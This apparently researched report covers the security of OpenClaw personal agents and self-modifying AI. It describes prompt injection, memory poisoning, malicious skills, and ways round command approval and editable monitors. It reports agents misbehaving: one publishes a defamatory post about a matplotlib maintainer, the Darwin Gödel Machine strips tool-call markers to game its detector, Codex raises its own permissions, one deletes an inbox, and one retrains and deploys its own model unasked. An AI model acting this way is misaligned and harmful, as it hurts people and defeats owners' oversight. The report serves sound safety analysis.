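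The agent can also change OpenClaw's settings. As of May, the tool for doing so refused to alter the settings that govern approval of shell commands. But the settings are in an ordinary file, which an unsandboxed agent can normally reach with a shell command. OpenClaw advises owners to treat anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator, which in a default installation would include the agent.

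Li and colleagues say the same design both makes agents usable by people who can't program and causes OpenClaw's most serious vulnerabilities. They compared eight agent platforms and found none that ran locally and was secure enough for a large company.

Asking the owner to approve each command would help only to a limited extent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 security tests of two proprietary agents, one of which ran on self-hosted open models. The testers found that attackers could hide instructions from a human reviewer while the agent still received them. They also got around a list of permitted commands, because some commands on it could start others. An owner who receives dozens of approval requests a day will probably also stop reading them.

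### What outsiders have done to OpenClaw agents

By 31 January 2026, scans had found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. Some may have required a password, so fewer may have been open to strangers. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, as of late November, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine. Container images, ready-made packages often used on servers, still accept connections from elsewhere by default, and OpenClaw tells owners to add authentication.

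Accepting connections only from the same machine isn't always enough to protect an agent, because the owner's web browser runs there too. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Oasis that a malicious webpage could take over a local agent while its owner was browsing.

Skills gave attackers another way in. Li and colleagues report that in early 2026 the project had no code review requirement for skills submitted to ClawHub. The available counts measure different things:

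| Count | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security's first audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 malicious (12%) |
| Later total for ClawHub | Not given | 1,184 malicious |
| Cisco's study of public agent skills | About 31,000 | 26% with at least one vulnerability |

Cisco's figure is the highest, but it counts vulnerabilities, which a careless author can leave by accident. The later ClawHub total has no denominator, so it can't show whether the malicious share rose or fell. The best available estimate of that share is therefore 12%, which covers only one marketplace at one early date and doesn't measure how many owners installed the malicious skills.

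Li and colleagues count more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw by April 2026, nine of them from four days in March. GitLab, a code-hosting company, lists flaws that let a skill write files outside its own folder and flaws that weakened the check on permitted commands. The number of advisories partly reflects OpenClaw's popularity, which leads many people to look for flaws.

The project has put more effort into security since then. According to OpenClaw, OpenAI supplied a security tool to harden the code, and the Chinese technology company Tencent added full-time maintainers and a direct line for reporting vulnerabilities. Owners can run a command that audits their settings, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. However, sandboxing was still off by default in September.

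Some attacks work through the agent's memory. Ma and colleagues placed plausible but false advice in emails, chat and forum posts, and marketplace listings that an agent had a legitimate reason to read. The agent saved the advice and acted on it in a later session, during an unrelated task. The attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials across four scenarios, four models and two ways of starting the task. The researchers propose separate memory zones with different levels of trust as a defence.

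### What agents have done to themselves

In these memory attacks, an outsider induced the agent to make the edit. An owner who opened the file afterwards would find an ordinary-looking note written by the agent, and might not be able to tell whether it came from an attacker, a misunderstanding like Monday's, or the owner's own request.

The security record provides very little information about changes that the agent initiates. OpenClaw doesn't treat a manipulated model as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past a permission, a login or a sandbox. An agent that writes a bad rule into SOUL.md is using a permission it already has, so the advisories are unlikely to include such cases, however common they are. Shao and colleagues measured agents becoming less safe as they changed themselves, but that work predates OpenClaw. The evidence on OpenClaw itself is mostly individual incidents,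 such as one in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts.

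## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

On 10 February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. By the next day, the agent had published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent had permission to rewrite the instructions that shaped its behaviour, but it is still uncertain whether it did and whether that led to the attack.

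### The rejected code and the attack

Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteers were struggling with poor contributions from coding agents, so the project required any new code to have a human who could show that they understood it. The agent's change addressed an issue labelled as a good first task. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts, that he had found the possible speed-up himself. He spent longer describing and testing it than the change would have taken, because he wanted to leave something easy for a newcomer. He closed the agent's submission as a matter of routine. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, whoever wrote it.

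The attack was about 1,100 words long. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the first post, the agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions for material to accuse him of hypocrisy. It guessed that he felt threatened by competition, called his decision prejudice, searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) reports that the agent then linked to the attack in the discussion of its rejected change.

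About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where somebody had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to retract its article because it included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

The agent's apology is dated 11 February, the same day as the attack. In the copy reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent calls its response "personal and unfair" and promises to read project policies before contributing. But it left the attack post online and kept sending code to other projects. The maintainers could refuse its code and block its account from their project, but they couldn't take the post down or switch the agent off, and they didn't know who owned it.

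### The owner's account

Six days after the attack, the owner came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to Shambaugh's summary of the setup, OpenClaw ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the owner's personal data. The owner also switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the underlying model as unidentified.

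The virtual machine protected only the owner, because the agent could still reach GitHub and the web. The owner had considered the risk to maintainers and thought it was small. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a technology forum, the owner wrote that at worst, maintainers could close the submission and block the account.

This was a hybrid deployment, so each provider received SOUL.md, the agent's persona file, whenever the agent used its model. The provider whose model wrote the attack must also have processed the attack's text. Because the work was split among providers, that provider couldn't see the agent's longer history, but it could still have refused or flagged the request. With a local model, no company would have received anything, and the only barrier to writing the attack would have been any tendency to refuse that remained in the model.

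The owner supervised the agent very lightly. They told it to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, submit changes and answer comments. They also told it to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. The owner would therefore see a post only after it was public. Their messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually told it to reply without asking.

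The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they told the agent only to "act more professional" when it reported the bad reaction. But in a comment quoted by Shambaugh, the agent wrote that its instructions after the incident were to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens arguing. The agent also claimed to have deployed itself, so its account isn't very reliable.

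### Who wrote the persona

The owner published the agent's SOUL.md, and the agent posted a copy that was identical except that it lacked the last few lines. The table shows where some lines of the published file came from, based on the owner's statements and Shambaugh's comparison with OpenClaw's default version.

| Line in SOUL.md | Likely author | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Have strong opinions" | OpenClaw, then someone who sharpened it | The default tells agents to have opinions |
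| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Owner | Spelling mistake and a human tone |
| "Don't stand down" | Unknown | The owner can't say when it appeared |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Probably a human | The owner can't say when it appeared, but the line misspells "amendment" |
| "This file is yours to evolve" | OpenClaw | Identical to the default |

In a statement quoted on Hacker News, the owner says they "assume" that "configuration drift" changed some of the text after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The misspelling in the free speech line makes it less likely that the agent wrote that line, since language models rarely misspell common words, although the agent could have copied it from somewhere. The owner also has a reason to play down their own part. The agent was unsure who wrote the file: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

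SOUL.md also required the agent to tell its owner whenever it changed the file. If the agent added the disputed lines, either it ignored this rule or the owner missed the notice.

A dated history of SOUL.md would largely settle the question. Shambaugh publicly asked for one before the owner came forward, but the owner's post included only a single version. Because the deployment was hybrid, the providers' logs could also show when each line first appeared, for as long as they kept them. If the model had run locally, the only evidence would have been on the owner's machine.

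### Competing explanations

Shambaugh's personal estimate is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. The 75% includes both the possibility that the owner made the agent's persona combative and the possibility that the agent did so by editing it. He thinks a mixture of the two is most likely, and he doesn't give separate odds for self-editing.

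The evidence against a human author is strong. The agent researched and published long posts in quick succession, faster than a person could. Its posts contain typical machine errors and mannerisms, whereas the owner's post has spelling mistakes and a wandering style. The agent's posts also use straight apostrophes, while the owner's uses curly ones. GitHub records show 59 hours of continuous activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack eight hours in.

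Most of this evidence can't rule out a human instruction. The owner could message the agent at any time, and a one-line order to retaliate would have left the same traces on GitHub. Bollinger and colleagues consider long bursts of non-human activity weak evidence that an agent is out of control, because they are easy to imitate. The owner is anonymous, waited six days and could have invented the published SOUL.md. But the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to cause trouble. There was also little reason to expect the story to spread.

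If nobody ordered the attack, the agent's persona is an obvious possible cause. SOUL.md included an instruction not to let humans "bully or intimidate" the agent, and a model already told that it was a programming god could have seen the rejection of its contribution that way. But the file also included an instruction not to be an "asshole", and it contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get past a model's safeguards. Shambaugh finds it remarkable how ordinary the file is.

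The evidence that the agent edited its own file is mainly that it had the opportunity. The default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, the owner rarely checked, and many lines read as if a model wrote them. But the owner could also have pasted in text written by a model, and no dated record shows the agent making any of the disputed edits.

The model itself may also have contributed. One commenter on Hacker News says that open-source contributors have long written furious posts after their changes were rejected, so the training data will include many examples. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when asked through their websites. That is a different test, because an agent in the middle of a dispute may never receive a request that sounds like one for defamation. While the model remains unknown, nobody can repeat the episode with the default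 SOUL.md to measure how much the persona mattered.

The exact explanation for the attack matters a great deal for oversight, because making SOUL.md read-only would prevent harmful self-edits but would not stop an owner from ordering an attack. Shambaugh argues that the explanation matters little, since personal attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way, and this is true for the people attacked.

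### Six more days

The owner knew about the bad reaction early enough to ask for more professional behaviour but left the agent running, so it is hard to describe them as merely inattentive, at least after the first complaint. They gave no reason for letting it continue, but Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

| Stage | Who could have intervened | With a local model |
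|---|---|---|
| Before the rejection | The owner, by locking or reviewing SOUL.md | The same |
| Writing the attack | The owner, by approving posts first; the provider of the model in use | The owner |
| Publication | GitHub, which hosted both the code account and the blog | The same |
| The next six days | The owner; GitHub; any provider that connected its customer with the story | The owner and GitHub |

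A single provider could have cut off only its own model, and the owner had already connected others. GitHub could have removed the account and the blog, but the agent would still have been running on the owner's virtual machine. Only the owner could shut everything down at once, and no public information linked the agent to a person. Proposals for agent identification are meant to provide such a link.

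Shambaugh eventually asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record.

### How unusual the case is

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, counted this case among 698 incidents. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI alongside words for deception or alarm and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model filtered these down to 183,420, which the paper describes as transcripts, although the filter was designed to keep doubtful posts.

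Claude Opus 4.6 then rated each remaining post on a scale up to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates reduced them to 698 incidents. About three quarters of these scored exactly 5, which the researchers used when the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. The matplotlib case was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

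In a check on 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. The sample is a bigger problem than the scoring. The 0.4% figure (698 out of 183,420) is a share of alarming posts on X and doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. Screenshots can also be fake. An incident is counted only if somebody notices it and posts about it, so an unattended agent on a private machine could do a lot without being counted.

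The collection can show that a behaviour occurs outside laboratories if the individual report is accurate. It is weaker evidence of trends. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about AI misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But OpenClaw became popular in the same months, and more people running agents would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or better reporting could explain the rise.

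The paper attributes the attack to the agent's own misalignment and not to malicious prompting, partly because the owner's published instructions didn't call for an attack. Nobody can verify those instructions, so the paper adds little independent evidence about the cause. The attack was also entirely public. Although it is the highest-scoring incident in the study, it lacks the secrecy that the paper's definition of scheming requires.

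### Other agents that changed themselves

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for cases of "goal-guarding", such as an agent rewriting its future instructions to protect its present goal, and found no explicit ones. In their closest example to self-modification, a Gemini agent edited a GitHub automation file to change its own permissions from reading a project's files to writing them. In another report, OpenAI's Codex detected that it was in read-only mode, raised its permissions and wrote a file anyway, though that change may not have outlasted the session. Each example depends on a single post on X.

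Some OpenClaw incidents that resemble self-modification have another cause. One agent began deleting its owner's inbox despite being told to confirm before acting. According to Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026), the instruction had disappeared when the scaffold condensed a long conversation. The agent hadn't edited any of its files. The owner couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer, according to a message Willison quotes. In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent using Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in a gym's booking site and cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list to move its owner up. The report of that incident contains no evidence of a self-edit.

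Apart from the agent that retrained its own model, there are therefore few documented cases in which an agent's changes to itself clearly mattered. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the best collections draw on places where somebody keeps records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, and the other 26 from AI companies' publications or confidential reports. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch them all "if applied", but on a private machine only the owner can apply it.

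## Self-improvement loops, from research code to a single laptop

When an OpenClaw agent edits its own files, nothing checks whether the edit improved the agent. Researchers have built agents that change themselves deliberately and test every change. The best-known early examples used hosted models, and one run could cost thousands of dollars. In November 2026, two Huawei researchers described a version that runs entirely on a laptop.

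### How a loop works

A self-improvement loop proposes a change to an agent, tests the changed version, keeps it if it does better, and repeats:

```
best = starting agent
record = empty list
repeat until the time or money runs out:
    candidate = propose_change(best, record)
    result = compare(candidate, best, test_tasks)
    if result favours candidate:
        best = candidate
    add candidate and result to record
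```

The proposer, which can be the agent itself or a separate model that never changes, uses the record to find what earlier attempts did wrong. The loop judges changes only by comparing scores on the test tasks, so it will keep a change that raises the score for a bad reason and discard a valuable one that the tasks don't measure. No person has to read the changes, which makes the loop fast but also lets the agent change without the owner's involvement.

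Most self-improvement loops work on problems that a computer can score. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69% of 45 published systems improve against a target such as a test suite or an answer key. Programming is well suited to automatic scoring, and the two best-known early systems were coding agents.

### Two systems from 2025

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduced SICA, an agent that could edit all of its own Python code but not the models it ran on, which were the hosted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. In each of 15 rounds, the best version so far looked through the results of earlier versions, chose an improvement and wrote it. The best version was the one with the highest weighted score, based half on solving tasks, a quarter on low cost and a quarter on speed. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so the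 agent soon built tools for editing selected parts. Later it added a tool that finds where a program defines a name. On 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, SICA's success rate rose from 17% to 53%. The run cost about $7,000.

SICA improved unevenly, scoring 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so it is hard to tell which edits helped. A five-minute limit on each problem held down the early scores, and much of the first improvement came from editing files faster. On mathematics and science questions, which o3-mini already answered well on its own, the loop raised scores very little.

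SICA used a language model as a monitor. About every 30 seconds, it checked whether the agent was stuck or had left its task, and it could cancel the agent's work. But the agent could edit the monitor's code, so the monitor wasn't a dependable check on self-modification.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also rewrote its own Python scaffold around hosted models. It kept every version that could still edit code, even those that scored worse than their parents, and could build on any of them later. Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent gave itself finer editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem, with a model choosing the best. The version developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on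 Polyglot, which it had never seen, so its gains were not limited to one test.

In a further experiment, the agent gamed its own evaluation. Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output without having run anything, and the researchers tasked the self-improvement loop with fixing this. Their scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and a detection program lowered the score.

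One version, node 114, reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the model still invented tool calls. Another version made real progress and scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the detector from the agent, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough in this case because the agent could still edit the code that added the markers.

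### A loop on one laptop

Wang and Kong (2026), in *Local-First RSI* (recursive self-improvement), ran their loop on an Apple M5 Max with 128 GB of memory, and no request left the machine. The loop improves only the prompt that tells a model how to condense a long conversation. This prompt is a small part of a scaffold, but it affects oversight. In the OpenClaw inbox incident, the owner's instruction to confirm before acting disappeared when the conversation was condensed.

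In each round, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, reads the current prompt and some information about its failures, then writes a new version. Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, uses the new prompt to condense a set of synthetic test texts. A fixed program searches the condensed texts for strings that should have survived, both markers and rules, and adds the two recall scores, for a maximum of 2.0. The loop keeps the new prompt only if its scores pass a statistical test. Qwen3-8B can't see the scoring program, and the loop saves each candidate as a separate file instead of overwriting the prompt in use. Neither model's weights change.

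The two models' weights take up between 6 and 18 GB, depending on the precision of the larger one, so a much cheaper computer could probably run the same loop.

The starting prompt scored 0.650. Wang and Kong made nine runs of ten rounds each and varied what the proposer received.

| Information for the proposer | Final scores | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs and a summary of past attempts | 2.000, 1.950, 0.825 | 3, 3, 0 |
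| Failed outputs only | 1.900, 1.600, 1.700 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Summary only | 1.925, 1.325, 1.825 | 2, 1, 3 |

The seven runs that kept at least two changes ended with scores between 1.6 and 2.0. In the run that kept none, the score rose from 0.700 to 0.825 through noise alone, since the prompt never changed. Scoring the same prompt again could shift results by as much as 0.4, so the table can't show which kind of information works best.

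The nine runs took 413 minutes in total and kept 20 changes, or about 21 minutes per kept change. Server outages and other work on the machine slowed two runs. Without those two runs, the figure is about 11 minutes. Undisturbed runs of ten rounds took 16 to 34 minutes each.

The loop achieved a modest result. It started from a weak prompt and, at best, matched a prompt written by a person, which had already scored 2.0. The paper covers one machine, one kind of task and one prompt.

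Wang and Kong report that a summary of past attempts added nothing measurable when the proposer could also see failed outputs. In early trials, the proposer received only lists of missing items and suggested the same vague fix for more than ten rounds. One complete example of a failed output was enough to end the repetition. They conclude that a weak proposer can't make progress without such examples. However, the runs in the last row of the table had none and did about as well as the others, so the conclusion may apply only to the early set-up.

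### Deciding which changes to keep

The first two versions of the loop went 30 rounds without accepting any change, even though average scores were rising. One problem was that the score recorded only success or failure, so it missed partial progress. The other was that the test pooled the results for each prompt before comparing the old prompt with the new one. Suppose an easy text goes from 1.6 to 1.8 and a hard one from 0.2 to 0.4. Both improve by 0.2, but in the pooled data that gain is small next to the difference of 1.4 between the texts.

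The replacement, a paired sign-flip test, compares each text only with itself. For text i, the difference is

d_i = average score with the new prompt − average score with the old prompt

If the new prompt made no real difference, each d_i would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore goes through the possible combinations of plus and minus signs and finds the fraction that give an average at least as high as the real one. This fraction is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this good by luck.

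Eight texts give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If all eight texts improved, only the original combination gives an average that high, so the one-sided p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004. The loop requires a value below 0.05, so it would keep the change. If seven texts improved by 0.1 and one got worse by 0.3, the average is still positive, but 65 of the 256 combinations give an average at least as high. The p-value is then about 0.25, and the loop discards the change. The first change that the repaired loop accepted had a p-value of 0.031, which is what five improvements in five pairs would give.

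A significance test protects against luck in a single comparison, but over ten rounds of worthless proposals, the chance that at least one passes at the 0.05 level could be as high as 40%. Wang and Kong also require a minimum improvement, which should reduce that risk.

### A program or a model as judge

Many tasks have no fixed program that can score them, and the obvious substitute is another language model. Wang and Kong tested this by using Qwen3-32B, running on the same laptop, to score the condensed texts from 0 to 10. They gave both judges one real improvement and several decoys, which were prompts that made the output sound better without preserving more information. The decoys flattered the reader, repeated the vocabulary of a marking scheme, or tidied the format.

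| Run | Decoys | Kept by the fixed program | Kept by the model | Model's verdict on the real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No gain |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Inconclusive |

The model kept 8 of 11 decoys and never chose the real improvement, while the program kept no decoys and chose the real improvement every time. In the first run, flattery raised the model's mark by 3 points but the true score by only 0.133. The real improvement raised the true score by 1.067 and left the model's mark almost unchanged.

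These totals overstate how much evidence there is. There were only five different decoys, three of which appeared in every run. The model kept those three in 8 of 9 cases and never kept the other two, which relied on length and self-congratulation. The comparison also favoured the program. The real improvement was a change the program had already accepted in the earlier experiment, and all the decoys were designed to get a language model's approval. None exploited the program's weakness, which is that it only checks for particular strings.

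The experiment is still good evidence against using a small local model as the only judge, because an owner who did so would have kept mostly worthless changes. It doesn't show that fixed programs are safe in general, since the detector that node 114 defeated was also a fixed program. The proposer couldn't tamper with Wang and Kong's program because it could change only a prompt. An agent with full access to the laptop could edit the program or its test texts, so some systems built to restrain such loops put the check outside the agent's reach.

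A fixed program also checks nothing outside its score. A new prompt could preserve every marker in the test texts and still drop an owner's instruction to ask before deleting email, if no test text contained an instruction like it. Shao and colleagues saw a similar effect when a workflow optimised for coding made an agent refuse far fewer harmful requests.

### Machine-learning work and a consumer graphics card

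*Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a self-improvement loop to building machine-learning models, a harder task than condensing text. Frontis-MA1 is an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University. It writes a program that trains a model on the data for a task, runs the program, and then uses the results to improve, repair or combine its earlier programs.

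The test was MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past data-science competitions. Each task could run for up to 12 hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, using at most 12 GB of its memory. The score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal against the human competitors.

| Model | Search method | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, before the extra training | Standard | 39.39% |
| Frontis-MA1 | Standard | 60.61% |
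| Frontis-MA1 | Enhanced | 71.21% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 68.18% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 72.73% |

The researchers removed from the training data any competitions that overlapped with the test. Training also helped on a different test, based on published scientific results, where the model matched the best known result on 7 of 10 tasks instead of 5. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because it is a difference of two medals in 66 attempts.

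The single-gaming-card budget covers only the programs the agent wrote, not running Frontis-MA1 itself. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights need 17.5 GB, more than the 12 GB limit, so the model presumably ran on other hardware. The enhanced search also spread its work over several cards, though it used no more computing in total. An owner would therefore need more than one ordinary gaming card to repeat the best result at the same speed, but would hardly need a data centre.

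People designed Frontis-MA1's training and search, and much of its training material came from a larger model, GLM-4.7, so it did not train itself either. Its developers say it falls short of full recursive self-improvement because the search system stays largely fixed while the agent improves other programs. It is closer to a component that someone could put into a self-improvement loop.

### How much of the gain is real

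The scores from a self-improvement loop tend to overstate its progress. If several versions are about equally good, the one with the highest score was probably the luckiest on the test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did. When a loop reused the same 16 questions to choose its changes, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

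SICA's 53% is open to this objection because it is the highest of 16 scores on the same 50 questions. Wang and Kong's real improvement was 1.067 on the texts the loop had used and 0.700 on texts it hadn't, so about a third of the gain didn't carry over.

A self-improvement loop also uses a lot of computing, which might have helped just as much without any self-modification. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using command-line tasks and hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When there were no test cases to guide the work, the original scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks, rewriting the scaffold over five rounds gave 67.4%, and making five separate attempts and letting the model pick the best gave 72.3%. In another experiment the loop had test cases, but the rewritten scaffold scored 63.2% on new tasks, the same as the original.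 *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) also finds that overfitting or extra computing explains a large share of the gains in many settings.

Self-modification worked much better on unfamiliar video games. Letting an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its memory, skills and tools while it played raised its average score on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games from 43.3 to 77.5. These changes were specific to each game. A personal agent's situation may be closer to this, since it does the same few jobs for one owner and doesn't need its changes to work anywhere else.

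### Whether the gains compound

A loop compounds if each improved version is also better at making the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a usable criterion: a system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and this must continue over a series of systems. No loop described here has been shown to meet this criterion.

Several of these loops can't get better at making improvements, because of how they work. In Wang and Kong's loop, the 8-billion-parameter model that writes the prompts stays the same throughout, and a better prompt for condensing text doesn't help it write the next prompt. *MetaRSI / RSI2* finds that published systems almost always keep the improvement procedure fixed.

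The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that self-improvement compounds. When its original version did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off, but improved versions that rewrote themselves kept gaining. This suggests that they had become better at rewriting, but it doesn't show that each generation improved faster than the last. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that an extended version of the system got a head start in grading mathematics from improvements it had learned on paper reviewing and robotics. The paper concludes that such gains can "potentially accumulate across runs", which is appropriately cautious because the evidence is a single transfer to a new field.

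*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI, reports the most direct test. The team ran a loop for eight days on hosted models, and it accepted seven rewrites of an agent that does machine-learning research. The final version matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years on four tests that the loop had not used. On a separate set of tasks, it also exploited flaws in its scoring in 32% of cases instead of 55%. This is strong evidence that a loop can produce improvements that carry over to new tasks.

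But the human-built agent had proposed all seven rewrites. To test whether an improved agent would be better at proposing them, the researchers compared a version from halfway through the run with the human-built agent. Each led three new runs of 50 rounds from the same starting point. The improved agent's runs ended at an average of 0.780, and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 rounds instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey published in November, also treats whether improvements compound as an open question.

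Apart from the training of Frontis-MA1, all of this work changed scaffolds and left the models' weights unchanged. Robeyns and colleagues expected greater risks from a system that could also change its weights, and at least one agent has since retrained its own model.

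## An agent that retrained its own model during maintenance work

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes experiments in which a coding agent retrained the open-weight model it ran on and deployed the new version. The agent's task was to fix wrong answers in an application that used the same model, and nobody had told it to train anything.

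### One model in two roles

The system was self-hosted, with no outside provider. One copy of the model powered the coding agent and another powered the application. Both copies loaded the same checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. Irregular chose this setup because organisations that host a capable model may well use it for several jobs. People who run agents at home have a similar reason to share one model, since a gaming card that holds a 27-billion-parameter model and a long conversation has little memory left for a second model.

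The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. When a user asked for a new column containing each rating minus 1.09, for example, the correct output was:

```
kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)
```

Because kelp is fictional, the model couldn't have learned it from the internet. The application scored 0% on a set of test queries, which the researchers used as a baseline for measuring what the agent achieved.

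The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version. It traced the wrong answers to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and replaced the original with the result. The application then ran on the new weights, as would every coding agent that started afterwards. The agent that did the work presumably finished on the old weights, which were already in memory.

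Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps. The training software takes an example, here a request paired with the correct kelp query, and measures how badly the model predicts the query. It then calculates how this error, L, would change if each weight moved slightly, and updates all the weights it is training:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After enough steps, the correct query becomes the model's most likely answer. The formula doesn't limit the effect to kelp. The same steps can also change how the model writes code, follows instructions and refuses requests, because it uses many of the same weights for those tasks.

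### When agents chose to retrain

Irregular found that whether an agent proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on its capability and on the tools and fixes available to it. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models also proposed it when neither the task nor the project's files suggested training or modifying the model.

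Agents were less reliable at completing the update than at proposing it. To complete it, an agent has to assemble good examples, get the training to run, check the result and make the application load the new weights. Better models will probably close much of that gap. The behaviour varied so much with the set-up that an owner can't use any single rate from these experiments to predict how often it will happen at home or in an office.

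### A drive to change itself or a loose instruction

Irregular uses "agentic self-modification" for any case where an agent changes the deployed model without explicit instructions to train, update weights or deploy. The term describes what the agent did, not why it did so.

Ordinary problem-solving mostly explains why the agent retrained its own model. Fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model something it has never seen, the task specified a result but not a method, and the agent had access to the tools. A human engineer might well have made the same choice, though a careful one would have asked before replacing a model that other services used.

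Agents were less likely to propose retraining when the application had a clear fix. This evidence favours the explanation that the task was loosely specified over the explanation that the agent was driven to change itself. If adding a short kelp manual to the application's prompt would solve the problem, an agent that mainly wanted to answer users' queries would do that, while one that wanted to retrain itself would have little reason to. The agent may still have had a weaker preference for retraining. The effect of tool access doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because an agent driven to change itself would need the tools too.

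A more direct test would give the application a different model from the agent's. If agents retrained that model just as often, the fact that they had been changing themselves would be incidental. This outcome seems more likely, since the agent only had to notice that the application's model didn't know about kelp to have a reason to retrain it.

Whether the agent retrained its model because its task was loosely worded or because it has a drive to change itself, the owner now has a model in service that nobody approved. An instruction to leave the model alone should prevent many cases caused by loose wording, but it might not restrain an agent with such a drive. Instructions can also fail by accident, as when an OpenClaw agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. Denying the agent permission to replace the model would work under both explanations.

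### Leaked data and a lost refusal

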